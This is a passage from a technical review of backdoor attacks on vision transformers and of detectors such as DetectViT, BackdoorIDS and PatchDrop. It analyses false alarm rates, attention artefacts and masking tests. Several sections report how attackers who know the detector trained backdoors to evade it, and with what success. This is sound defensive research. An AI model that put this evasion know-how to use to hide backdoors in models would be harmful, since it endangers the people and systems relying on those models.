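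Clean heads could therefore send most of their attention to different places and still score high on agreement, provided they all favour the same patch. Ordinary photographs can contain such patches, as the next section describes. The calculation may also explain why TrojViT is harder to detect than BadViT. The average peak cosine on TrojViT's triggered images is 0.98. If each head divides its attention to the trigger equally among nine patches, it must give the trigger about 70% of its attention to reach that value.

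High agreement between heads on clean images leaves less room for a trigger to raise the score, but it doesn't prevent detection. DetectViT caught over 99% of BadEncoder's triggered images on a self-supervised encoder, so self-supervised training doesn't rule out detection. A contrastive model whose heads are nearly identical on clean images would be a harder test.

### What the detector responds to in TrojViT

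If TrojViT leaves the encoder unchanged, as Huang and colleagues assume, DetectViT would flag the same images at the same rate on a clean copy of the model, which means it would be detecting the attention-grabbing pattern rather than the backdoor.

Results from the original attack fit this reading. When Zheng and colleagues added their nine-patch trigger to ImageNet test images, a DeiT-Small that they hadn't yet modified assigned 31% of them to the target class. With the triggers of five other attacks, it did so less than 0.1% of the time. TrojViT's trigger is thus partly an adversarial example. The effect was smaller in larger models, at 6% to 7% for DeiT-Base and ViT-Base.

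BadVision's trigger has a similar origin. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) optimised a faint perturbation against the clean encoder, so that any image carrying it would produce features close to those of a chosen target image. They then trained the encoder to respond to it. Part of the disturbance in attention may therefore predate the backdoor, but Huang and colleagues report no comparison with a clean encoder.

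The DetectViT paper acknowledges that its scores should respond to anything that influences attention in this way, including adversarial examples. A defender may want to catch those too, since an adversarial image is suspicious whichever model receives it. But a flagged image doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

Huang and colleagues also use TrojViT to explain why detectors based on embeddings, the encoder's output vectors, perform badly. They say the attack leaves the embeddings of triggered images indistinguishable from those of clean ones. This can't be literally true if the encoder is unchanged, because the classification head receives only the final state of the class token and could not separate triggered images from clean ones unless that state differed. The difference may be one that those detectors don't measure.

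The paper gives a similar explanation for Low-Frequency, but its results contradict it. DeDe, a detector that uses a trained decoder to look for abnormal embeddings, had an AUC of 0.00 on that attack. If the embeddings were indistinguishable, the AUC would be near 0.5. An AUC of zero means DeDe separated the clean and triggered images perfectly but rated the clean ones as more suspicious.

### False alarms and the choice of calibration images

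The bell-curve assumption implies a false positive rate of at most about 0.27% for the two thresholds together. DetectViT's rate is within that limit on BadCLIP, at 0.17%, but is about six times the limit on BadViT, 11 times on BadVision and 22 times on TrojViT. In the TrojViT test, DetectViT raised 564 false alarms, while the limit is equivalent to about 26.

The mismatch between calibration and test images described earlier is probably the main reason. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with six other calibration sources: photographs of food, pets, places and flowers, and two collections of everyday objects. The table gives the false positive rates with 128 images from each source.

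| Calibration source | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.58% | 5.94% | 0.17% | 3.00% |
| Lowest of the seven | 1.58% | 3.66% | 0.17% | 0.16% |
| Median of the seven | 2.94% | 6.47% | 6.34% | 3.00% |
| Highest of the seven | 9.39% | 13.73% | 8.52% | 5.84% |

The choice of source had little effect on detection. DetectViT still caught every triggered image on BadViT and BadCLIP, 89% to 93% on TrojViT, and 91% to 97% on BadVision. But BadCLIP's rate of 0.17% is clearly the exception among the seven sources. The next lowest rate was 2.65%, and the median was 37 times the headline figure.

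No source of calibration photographs works best in every case. PASCAL VOC, one of the collections of everyday objects, gave the lowest false positive rate on BadVision and the highest on TrojViT. A defender would have struggled to predict this, because the calibration photographs were the same and only the model and test images changed.

Going from 64 to 128 calibration images lowered the false positive rate in 24 of the 28 combinations of image source and attack. Huang and colleagues say that results over ten random draws vary very little once the set has 32 or 64 images. But on TrojViT, doubling the iNaturalist set from 64 to 128 images cut the false positive rate from 13.82% to 5.94%, so the larger set seems worth the small extra effort. A larger set can't correct for a source whose images score differently from the ones the model will receive.

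A defender who has clean images of the expected kind can easily measure the false alarm rate in advance by running the detector on them, or can use them for calibration in the first place. Even without such images, if the detector flags 6% of everyday traffic, most of those flags are almost certainly false alarms, unless attacks are very common. The defender could then raise the thresholds. The detector should still miss few triggers on BadViT and BadCLIP, because an AUC of 1.00 means that the scores of clean and triggered images hardly overlap. The scores overlap more on TrojViT, so stricter thresholds would miss more triggers there.

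### How many of the flags are right

The precision of the flags depends on the true and false positive rates and on the share $\pi$ of incoming images that are triggered:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

For BadCLIP at $\pi = 0.05$, this is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0017), or about 97%. The table applies the formula to the four main results, first with 5% of images triggered, as in the experiments, and then with one in 1,000.

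| Share of images with a trigger | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 45% | 97% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 6.0% | 1.5% | 37% | 3.1% |

Even when 5% of images are triggered, more than half of DetectViT's flags on TrojViT are wrong. When one in 1,000 is triggered, a batch of 10,000 images contains ten triggered ones, and DetectViT would raise about nine correct flags and 593 false ones. BadCLIP's figures also depend on the fortunate choice of calibration source. With the median false positive rate of 6.34%, its precision falls from 97% to 45% when 5% of images are triggered, and from 37% to 1.6% when one in 1,000 is.

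At these rates, rejecting every flagged image would be a mistake. DetectViT is better suited to a first screening, after which a slower test or a person checks the flagged images. In the TrojViT case, the slower test would need to run on only about 6% of images.

### Attackers who know the detector

The results so far are for attackers who did not try to evade DetectViT. Huang and colleagues also simulated attackers who know the two scores and train the backdoor to evade detection by one or both.

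The defender fared best against BadViT. DetectViT caught every triggered image, even when the attacker tried to avoid one or both scores. Trying to avoid both also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 83% to 41%, which a user would notice in ordinary testing.

On BadVision, detection fell from 96% to zero when the attacker targeted only the entropy variance. The attack still succeeded on 35% of triggered images, compared with 99% before, and caption quality on clean images barely changed. When the attacker targeted both scores, detection stayed at zero and the attack succeeded on 11%. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the caption mentions a plane, so a few of these successes may come from photographs of real aircraft.

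BadCLIP fell between these two cases. Targeting one score didn't reduce detection, but targeting both reduced it to 0.32%, with an attack success rate of 15% and no loss of accuracy on clean images.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the two scores are "unavoidable fingerprints" of backdoors in vision transformers, and that an attacker can't suppress them without destroying the attack. That is too strong, because the attacker who knew the detector still had a 35% success rate. In the original BadVision test, DetectViT missed four of the 100 triggered images, so at most four both escaped detection and fooled the model. When the attacker knew the detector, 35 did, about nine times as many, although the attack succeeded nearly two thirds less often overall.

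An attacker who can submit several images also needs only one to work. If the attempts were independent, three images with a 35% chance each would give a 73% chance of at least one success. The real chance may be lower, because the backdoor might keep failing on similar images.

The TrojViT test adds no evidence on whether DetectViT's scores generalise, though Huang and colleagues see its results as confirmation that they do. The simulated attacker retrained only the classification head, so it couldn't change the encoder's attention and had no means of evading the detector. This is also why the results were identical in every setting, down to the last decimal.

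These experiments support the more modest conclusion that evading DetectViT tends to make an attack less reliable or the model less accurate. They cover only a few settings for each attack, so a persistent attacker might find others that evade detection with a smaller loss of reliability or accuracy. According to Karayalçin and colleagues, researchers have already built attacks that avoid detectors based on unusual attention.

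### Triggers and models outside the tests

The whole-image triggers in these tests were two optimised patterns and one change in spatial frequencies. Huang and colleagues report no results for WaNet's warp, which the blocking defence hardly affected. They also did not test SSBA, which hides a different pattern in each image, or BPP, which subtly reduces the number of colour levels. Their blended attack used an optimised pattern instead of the standard fixed picture.

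An optimised pattern may disturb attention more than a warp of similar visibility, so the good results on BadVision and Blended-Optimized don't settle the matter. This gap should be fairly easy to fill, because Karayalçin and colleagues were able to download ViT-Base models with WaNet and SSBA backdoors from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and attacked models. Huang and colleagues took two of their attacks from the same collection.

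The DetectViT tests also didn't cover every kind of patch trigger. They used a clearly visible patch, whereas Yuan et al. (2023), in *You Are Catching My Attention*, describe variants of BadViT that make the trigger fainter by limiting its strength. A fainter patch would presumably attract less attention, but it is unclear how faint it could be before the detector missed it or the attack stopped working.

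Besides the need for a class token, Huang and colleagues name one limitation. They say DetectViT can't defend against backdoors triggered by unusual natural features instead of an added pattern, because a triggered image then looks like a clean one. Their example is the attack in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), but that attack's trigger is an added pattern of about 20 by 20 pixels. Its unusual data are the images the attacker trains on, which differ from the model's original training data.

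DetectViT might still miss that attack, but for a different reason. Liu and Zhang describe it as changing the adapter that connects the vision encoder to the language model. If the encoder stays clean, its attention reveals the trigger only when the small pattern already stands out in an ordinary model's attention.

Some backdoors respond to natural features, which Abbasi and colleagues call semantic triggers. Their examples are clothing colour, accessories and background objects. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to take new photographs. They searched public image collections for objects, such as jeans, chairs and chain-link fences, that often appear beside others. They gave the images containing the chosen object a false label and trained models on them.

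On average across three such triggers, the models assigned 68% of images containing the trigger object to the target class. Their accuracy on clean images was 72%, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor. Four existing defences performed badly. STRIP, which checks whether an image's label stays unusually stable when the image is altered, identified only 4% of the triggered images. The most successful of the four found 65% of the poisoned training images, but removing them and retraining lowered the attack's success rate by only 4 percentage points.

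All of those models were convolutional networks, so the experiments don't show how a natural trigger affects class-token attention. The signal may be weak, because a chair covers many patches and a clean model would attend to it anyway. Still, an attacker who trains the whole encoder on images of chairs could make the heads converge on chairs more than usual, and DetectViT might detect that. Huang and colleagues state this limitation but don't test it.

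## Sharp attention peaks in ordinary images

In many vision transformers, clean images also produce sharp attention peaks, usually on a few patches of sky, wall or other plain background. This is a problem for a detector that looks for attention peaks, because it relies on clean images not having them.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these peaks to patch tokens with an unusually large norm (the length of the token's vector). They mainly studied the largest version of DINOv2, which has 40 layers. At its output, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150, a cutoff they chose by eye. On a 14 by 14 grid, that share would be four or five patches per image.

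The affected patches closely resembled their neighbours, so the model could discard their content and lose little information about the image. To find out what their tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the image only 22.8% of the time from a large-norm token, compared with 41.7% from an ordinary token. But they identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time from a large-norm token, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary token and 87.3% from the class token. The researchers concluded that the model uses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. Large-norm tokens are often called artefact tokens, or attention sinks when the emphasis is on the attention they receive.

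Darcet and colleagues gave the models somewhere else to store this information by adding registers. A register is an extra learned token, much like the class token, but the model discards its output. They trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DeiT-III (a successor to DeiT) with four registers each, and the large-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. An algorithm that uses DINOv2's features to find objects without labels improved much more, from 35.3% to 55.4% on one set of photographs.

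### A small set of neurons

Adding registers this way requires retraining the model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to avoid this. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the large norms appear after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and strong class-token attention follows. Across 1,000 images, fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active on the affected patches.

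Jiang and colleagues then looked for similar neurons in the layers before the large norms appear. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The large norm and the attention peak moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange the peaks in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had almost no effect. When they moved the activations to an extra, untrained token outside the image, the attention maps became clean and zero-shot ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Deleting the activations altogether lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model depends on having them somewhere.

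The process may start earlier than those neurons. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, followed background patches through the 24 layers of DINOv2-Large on 100 photographs. The patches that later became artefacts first attended heavily to the class token, giving it 40% of their attention in layer 15. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, where Jiang and colleagues also place the change. The class token began to concentrate its attention on these patches around layers 18 to 20.

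Blocking patches from reading the class token cut the artefacts' average norm by 76% and their share of the class token's final-layer attention from 28.6% to 11.5%. The 28.6% is high partly because Ma and colleagues selected background patches that received more attention than any patch of the main object. The drop is still good evidence that some of these peaks come from the class token reading back information it had supplied itself.

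### Which models have them

Darcet and colleagues examined six sizes of DINOv2 and found large-norm tokens only in the three largest. That size threshold doesn't carry over to other models. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found no large-norm tokens in the original DINO or in the Small and Base versions of DINOv2, but found them in DeiT-III Small and OpenCLIP Base (*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*). OpenCLIP Base had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP Huge.

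They also found that some patches in DINOv2-Large had very high class-token attention but ordinary norms at the output. This comes from heatmaps of a few images, but it suggests that a defender can't rule out harmless peaks just by checking the norms.

Among the models in the backdoor experiments, LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, which BadVision attacks, has the best measurements. In *Bifocal*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the unmodified encoder on four sets of ordinary images. In the layer they examined, the eight patches with the largest norms, out of 576, received 17% to 22% of the class token's attention. On average, each received 14 to 19 times as much as an ordinary patch. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) also report large-norm tokens in a standard vision transformer trained on labels.

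| Model | Backdoor experiments | Artefact tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | BadVision; BYE on LLaVA-1.5 | Present in the clean encoder |
| ViT-Base | Blocking defence | Likely, since Shi and colleagues found them in a similar model |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | BadCLIP, Blended-Optimized | Unclear; OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 has them |
| DeiT-Tiny, DeiT-Small | BadViT, TrojViT | Unclear; DeiT-III Small has them |

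Even the first row is somewhat uncertain, because BadVision retrains the encoder and could change its artefacts. Huang and colleagues don't report whether any of their attacked models have such tokens. The conclusions that follow about backdoor detectors are therefore inferred from clean models.

### Effects on location, entropy and agreement

The location of the peak is the least reliable signal. In LLaVA's encoder, about 60% of the eight most-attended patches were also among the eight with the largest norms, and only about 10% lay on the object that the test question asked about. A defender who covered the attention peak would usually cover background and could easily leave a trigger in place. Artefacts are also more common near the edges of the image, so a peak in the corner, where BadViT places its trigger, isn't unusual in itself. The blocking defence may be less affected because gradient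 rollout also accounts for the predicted class.

In the earlier example with 196 patches, a trigger in one patch with a score advantage of 5 took 43% of the attention and lowered the entropy from 5.28 to 3.68. If the clean image already has one artefact patch with the same advantage, its entropy is 3.68 before any trigger is added. Adding the trigger gives each of the two patches 30% of the attention and lowers the entropy only to 3.17, a drop of 0.51 instead of 1.60. A threshold set on a model without artefacts would also flag the clean image.

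BYE may face a similar problem, although it reads attention inside the language model. Jiang and colleagues found that artefacts from a CLIP encoder also produced peaks in the language model's attention to the image. A clean photograph with a plain background could therefore have lower entropy than BYE is designed for.

The effect on agreement between heads is harder to predict. The model rescales every token to a standard length before the attention step, so it isn't obvious why the norm should matter at all. Yin and colleagues explain that a large norm comes from a few very large entries in the token's vector. These entries point in nearly the same direction in every image, and the rescaling preserves direction. The attention score of patch $j$ in one head then splits into two parts:

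$$s_j = G\rho_j + g_j, \qquad a_j \propto e^{G\rho_j}\, e^{g_j}$$

$\rho_j$ measures how closely the token points in the shared direction, $g_j$ depends on the rest of its content, and $G$ is the same for all patches in a head. If an artefact's $\rho_j$ is 0.8 higher than that of other patches, a head with $G = 5$ multiplies the artefact's relative weight by $e^4$, or about 55, while a head with $G = -5$ divides it by the same factor.

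Yin and colleagues note that the size and sign of $G$ differ between heads. This could raise either of DetectViT's scores on clean images. If most heads in a layer have a large positive $G$, they concentrate their attention on the same background patches. Suppose two heads each give 20% of their attention to the same eight patches of 576, and spread the rest evenly over separate halves of the image. Their cosine similarity is 0.69, though they share only those eight patches. If only some heads have a large positive $G$, their attention is much narrower than that of the other heads, which raises the entropy variance. This might be one reason clean heads differ so much in entropy on BadVision's model.

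### Attention weight and contribution

A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on the class token, because each patch contributes its weight times its value vector. Later layers determine which parts of the combined result affect the answer. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Value vector | (0.3, 0.4) | (4, −3) |
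| Weight times value | (0.24, 0.32) | (0.80, −0.60) |
| Length of the contribution | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Effect on class A, weights (1, 0) | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Effect on class B, weights (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0 |

Patch 2 has a quarter of patch 1's attention, but its contribution is two and a half times as long. It also contributes more to class A, but it contributes nothing to class B because the two entries of its contribution cancel. The length of a contribution is therefore a better guide than the attention weight, but still an imperfect one.

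Artefact tokens may often be like patch 1. In DINOv2-Large, Baxevanakis and colleagues saw tokens with short value vectors but long key vectors, which can attract attention. Darcet and colleagues noticed that the step that computes OpenCLIP's value vectors seemed to filter the artefacts out. Both observations come from looking at a few maps, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models.

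Artefacts can still affect the output. When *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) replaced them with nearby ordinary tokens in the last layers of CLIP ViT-L/14, the share of correct first choices on an image-caption matching test rose from 35.3% to 37.5%. This doesn't show whether the artefacts' value vectors matter, because removing a peak also frees attention for other patches.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested more directly whether the class token's output comes from the patches it attends to. They used DINOv2 models trained with registers and let the class token in the last layer read either only the patches or only the registers. In the Small and Base models, reading only the patches gave almost the same set of image representations as the full model. In the Large and Giant models, the match was poor. For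 one image in the Giant model, the attention map looked clean, but the output from the patches was practically unrelated to the full output (cosine similarity −0.009).

Lappe and Giese found a similar separation in large models without registers, so registers aren't the only cause. In these models, the class token carries its own earlier state forward, and that state can dominate the result. By the last layer, the model may already have most of its answer, in which case the attention map describes only a minor addition.

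The results for the smaller models are the best argument for still using attention as evidence, because most of the backdoor experiments used models of Base size or smaller, where the patches as a group may well supply most of the output. But the comparison treated all the patches as one group, so it doesn't show that the weights rank individual patches correctly.

Detecting a backdoor also requires less of the attention weights than explaining the model's answer does. The weights only need to change reliably when a trigger is present, even if the patch with the largest weight isn't the one that determines the answer. DetectViT's high AUC on BadVision suggests that detection can work in a model with artefacts, since the clean images presumably had them too.

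### What a detector could do

DetectViT already sets its thresholds separately for each model, which is the most obvious precaution. If every clean image has similar artefacts, they raise both the calibration scores and the threshold. The artefacts then cause few false alarms but make a trigger harder to detect. If they vary from image to image, the standard deviation of the scores grows and the threshold rises further.

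Because artefacts tend to appear in uniform areas, the calibration photographs should probably have about as much plain background as the images the model will receive. A mismatch might explain some of the large differences in false positive rates between calibration sources. Comparing false positive rates on images with plain and busy backgrounds would be an easy way to test this.

Moving artefacts to an extra token would remove many harmless peaks without retraining. When Jiang and colleagues did this in a version of LLaVA, its average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. But if a trigger activates the same neurons as the artefacts, its peak would also move to the extra token, and the detector could miss it. Registers learned in training carry a related risk, because information from a trigger could reach the class token through a register without producing a peak on a patch.

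Jiang and colleagues tested their method on a related attack, in which misleading text written on an object makes CLIP misclassify it. They located the text with text-recognition software and moved the artefacts onto it, which removed much of its local information. The attack's success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text. A backdoor trigger would be harder to counter this way because the defender doesn't know where it is.

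Yin and colleagues instead subtract the part of the attention map that a patch's norm predicts. Before the correction, 64% to 75% of the patches in the top 5% by norm were also in the top 10% by attention. Afterwards 46% to 50% were, compared with 10% expected by chance, so the correction only partly solves the problem. It could also weaken the signal from a trigger whose token has a large norm.

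Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors is another option:

$$b_i = \frac{\tilde a_i \lVert v_i\rVert}{\sum_j \tilde a_j \lVert v_j\rVert}$$

In the two-patch example, this gives patch 2 a share of 71% instead of 20%. It should suppress artefacts with short value vectors while keeping a trigger that contributes strongly, although it would still miss the cancellation for class B. Huang and colleagues tested neither registers nor value weighting. Their two scores could be computed from $b_i$ instead of $\tilde a_i$, so rerunning the same attacks would show whether this reduces false alarms and whether it also suppresses any triggers.

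## Masking patches to test whether the trigger controls the output

Even a corrected attention weight is only indirect evidence that a patch affects the output. A defender can check more directly by covering parts of the image and watching how the output changes. The blocking defence covered one region per image, the one with the highest map values. Other methods cover many random regions, so they don't need a map.

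Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) presented one such method, *BackdoorIDS*, in March, some months before the same group's DetectViT. They claim that while a trigger is active, the image's ordinary content gets almost no attention, whether the trigger is a small patch or a faint pattern over the whole image. Once masking disables the trigger, they say, attention quickly returns to that content, which they call attention restoration. The detector looks for a sudden change in the encoder's embedding of the image and doesn't use attention itself.

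### From masked copies to clusters

BackdoorIDS divides every image into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 squares, whatever patch size the model uses. On a 224-pixel image, each square is 14 pixels wide. It masks the squares one at a time in random order and saves the image after each step, so $x_0$ is the original image, $x_1$ has one square masked and $x_{256}$ is fully masked. The encoder processes the first three quarters of this sequence, about 192 images. Huang and colleagues leave out the rest because even clean images' embeddings shift sharply once that much is masked.

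BackdoorIDS then averages the cosine distances between the first $k = 5$ embeddings:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}, \qquad \tilde P = \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}$$

The paper calls $\tilde P$ a local density, although a small value means the embeddings lie close together. BackdoorIDS multiplies $\tilde P$ by a factor $s$ to get the radius for DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. DBSCAN links embeddings that have enough neighbours within the radius, and each chain of linked embeddings forms a cluster. If the sequence forms more than one cluster, BackdoorIDS flags the image. Huang and colleagues set $s$ to 5 for small networks trained from scratch and to 50 for CLIP and LLaVA.

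Suppose $s = 50$ and a triggered image's first five embeddings are 0.0004 apart on average, which gives a radius of 0.02. If the embedding jumps by 0.3 when the trigger stops working, DBSCAN can't link the two parts of the sequence. A clean image's first five embeddings might be 0.004 apart, for a radius of 0.2. If the embedding then moves in steps of 0.01, the whole sequence stays in one cluster, even if the last embedding is far from the first.

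### When the mask reaches the trigger

The method relies on the trigger staying unmasked for the first few steps. If the trigger fits in one square, the chance that the first five steps cover it is 5/256, or about 2%. The first five embeddings include the unmasked image, so they involve only four masked squares and the chance is 4/256, or 1.6%. The table also gives the chance for a trigger that fills four squares and for one that covers the whole image.

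| Squares masked | Chance of covering a one-square trigger | Chance of covering at least one of four squares | Share of a whole-image trigger covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| 64 | 25% | 69% | 25% |
| 128 | 50% | 94% | 50% |
| 192 | 75% | 99.6% | 75% |

In a quarter of random orders, a one-square trigger is still visible when the sequence ends, so there is no jump to detect. The triggers in the experiments were larger. BadCLIP's 32-pixel square fills four of the grid's squares and extends 2 pixels into the twelve around them.

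Masking removes a one-square trigger in a single step but removes only 1/256 of a whole-image trigger at each step, so half of the pattern is gone after 128 steps in every image. This gradual loss causes a sudden change in the embedding only if the encoder stops responding to the pattern abruptly at some threshold. Huang and colleagues say that the trigger loses its effect when the mask has affected almost half of it, and that attention then returns to the ordinary content and the embedding shifts sharply between neighbouring steps. If the encoder instead responded in proportion to how much of the pattern was left, the embedding would change smoothly and BackdoorIDS would miss the trigger.

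### Results by attack and model

As in the DetectViT tests, 5% of the images carried a trigger.

| Attack | Encoder | Task | Trigger | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | House numbers | 10-pixel white square on a 32-pixel image | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| DRUPE | ResNet-34 | Traffic signs | The same white square | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet classes | Optimised 32-pixel square | 93.1% | 28.4% |
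| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet classes | Optimised 32-pixel square | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder | Captions | Optimised whole-image pattern | 97.0% | 23.8% |

BackdoorIDS detects most triggers but raises many false alarms. On BadVision, it flagged 97 triggered images and about 452 clean ones. Rejecting every flagged image would cut BadCLIP's success rate on the vision transformer from 99.99% to 4.12%, but would also lower accuracy on clean images from 61.4% to 46.9%, because a rejected clean image counts as an error. Some false alarms may come from the clustering rule, which counts distinct labels. Common DBSCAN code gives outliers their own label, so one outlying embedding could be enough to flag a clean image.

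A coarser grid, with 8 by 8 squares, looks like a better default for this model. For BadCLIP on the vision transformer, it lowered the false positive rate from 25.8% to 6.7%, although the true positive rate also fell, from 95.8% to 86.4%. When 5% of images are triggered, the share of flagged images that contain the trigger rises from 16% to 41%. The coarser grid also reduces the number of masked copies from about 192 to 48.

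The DRUPE result is lower partly because the trigger often failed to control the output. BackdoorIDS missed 109 of the 632 triggered images, and the attack worked on only 49% of those, compared with 90% of the images it caught. This is expected if BackdoorIDS responds to the trigger's control over the output and not just to its presence. Still, for about 8% of all triggered images, the attack worked and BackdoorIDS missed it.

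### Does attention return to the image?

BackdoorIDS detected most of the triggered images on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which are convolutional networks with no attention weights. A sudden change in the embedding therefore doesn't require attention restoration. The two may well happen together in a vision transformer, but Huang and colleagues show this only in example attention maps. They don't measure attention at each masking step to check whether it changes when the embedding does.

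For a whole-image trigger, even a perfect attention map couldn't establish the first half of the claim. If patch $i$ has ordinary content $x_i$ and the trigger adds a faint pattern $\delta_i$, the model's first linear map $E$ gives

$$E(x_i + \delta_i) = E x_i + E \delta_i$$

A patch's ordinary content and the trigger pattern enter the same token, and the class token gives that token a single weight. If a patch of sky gets a weight of 0.1, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the sky and how much from the pattern. The attention maps therefore can't show that ordinary content gets almost no attention. Huang and colleagues later called this kind of hijacking only partial.

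The evidence has to come from masking, which tests what affects the output. If covering ordinary content barely changes the embedding while a patch trigger is active, that content contributes little. When the trigger covers the whole image, masking a square removes both content and part of the pattern, so a stable embedding shows only that the encoder doesn't need that square. Researchers who have the trigger could separate the two by keeping the pattern fixed and changing the photograph underneath. If the embedding stayed the same, the pattern would be controlling it, though this still wouldn't show where the attention went.

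BadVision's trigger is the only whole-image trigger in the BackdoorIDS paper. When the group retested BackdoorIDS for DetectViT, it detected 45% of the images with the Blended-Optimized trigger. It detected none of the images with the Low-Frequency trigger but flagged 26% of the clean images in that test, so the triggered images produced fewer jumps than the clean ones. The Low-Frequency trigger may have faded gradually or survived to the end of the masking sequence. In either case, whole-image triggers don't always produce a sharp transition.

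### PatchDrop and PatchShuffle

Disturbing patches to expose a backdoor in a vision transformer is an older idea. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) proposed two tests based on the predicted label. Other researchers sometimes group these tests with attention-based defences, but neither uses attention weights.

PatchDrop removes a random selection of squares, and PatchShuffle rearranges the squares at random. The defender repeats each operation $T$ times and counts how often the label changes:

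$$C(x) = \#\{\,t \le T : f(\tilde x_t) \neq f(x)\,\}$$

Here $f$ gives the predicted label, $\tilde x_t$ is the altered image in trial $t$, and # is the number of trials that meet the condition. The defender counts trials separately for dropping and shuffling, and sets the thresholds using fewer than 1,000 clean images. An image is flagged if dropping changes its label more often than for 90% of clean images, or if shuffling changes it less often than for 90% of them.

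The two tests rely on opposite effects. A vision transformer stayed accurate on clean CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign images with almost half their content missing, but a patch trigger's success rate fell markedly when only a little was removed. Shuffling scrambled the objects and sharply lowered clean accuracy, but did not stop ReFool, an attack that blends a reflection into the whole picture. Doan and colleagues suggest that vision transformers learn to recognise such triggers wherever their pieces appear.

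PatchDrop detects triggered images by their label changes, while BackdoorIDS relies on triggered images being unusually stable at first. The two are compatible because PatchDrop drops a new set of squares in each trial and only occasionally covers the trigger. On an 8 by 8 grid, dropping six squares covers a one-square trigger 9.4% of the time. Over 20 trials, the chance of covering it at least once is 86%, but the expected number of hits is only about two. Two label changes can reveal a trigger only if the labels of clean images hardly ever change.

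The results for the standard vision transformer fit this. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Test images | BadNets (patch trigger) | ReFool (whole-image trigger) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% / 0.5% | 90.0% / 16.8% |
| Traffic signs | 94.9% / 1.2% | 84.1% / 4.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.8% / 35.3% | 90.9% / 12.3% |

On Tiny ImageNet, where clean predictions were less stable, the method wrongly flagged over a third of clean images in the BadNets test. That is more than the thresholds should allow, since each test should flag at most about 10% of clean images. But Doan and colleagues say the method's false alarm rate on vision transformers is under 3%.

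The tests work less well on convolutional networks. On Tiny ImageNet with ReFool, they caught only 12% of triggered images on ResNet18. Doan and colleagues also built WaNet backdoors that succeeded more than 98% of the time, but their main detection results cover only BadNets and ReFool, so those results don't show whether shuffling can detect WaNet's warping trigger.

### Covering a patch or removing it

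Masking is an intervention that removes part of the image but also adds the mask itself. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares in ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted classes such as maze and crossword puzzle. Its prediction changed quickly even when they covered the least relevant squares first. A sudden change under masking can therefore be a response to the mask rather than to the loss of a trigger. This is a concern for BackdoorIDS, which masks up to three quarters of the image.

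Dropping patch tokens from a vision transformer largely avoids this. When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens from a ViT-Small, the model usually kept its original prediction or chose a related class. BackdoorIDS covers squares that needn't match the model's patches, so it doesn't get this benefit. If it used the model's patch grid, it could drop tokens instead, but it would then work only on transformers.

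Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, remove each of the 196 patch tokens in turn and measure the change in the score of a class:

$$\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$$

where $\hat y$ is the score with all tokens and $\hat y_{-k}$ the score without token $k$. Applied to the class the model predicts, a large $\Delta_k$ on a small sticker would be better evidence that the sticker controls the answer than a high attention weight.

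Removing one token at a time can miss a trigger with redundant parts. Suppose the target class scores 0.98 when either of two trigger patches is present, and 0.03 when both are removed. Removing either patch alone gives $\Delta_k = 0$. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe a similar problem with two triggers in one image, where covering the weaker one changes nothing while the stronger one is active. A large effect can also have a harmless cause. Kang and colleagues found that ordinary models rely on watermarks and background details.

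### The cost of many forward passes

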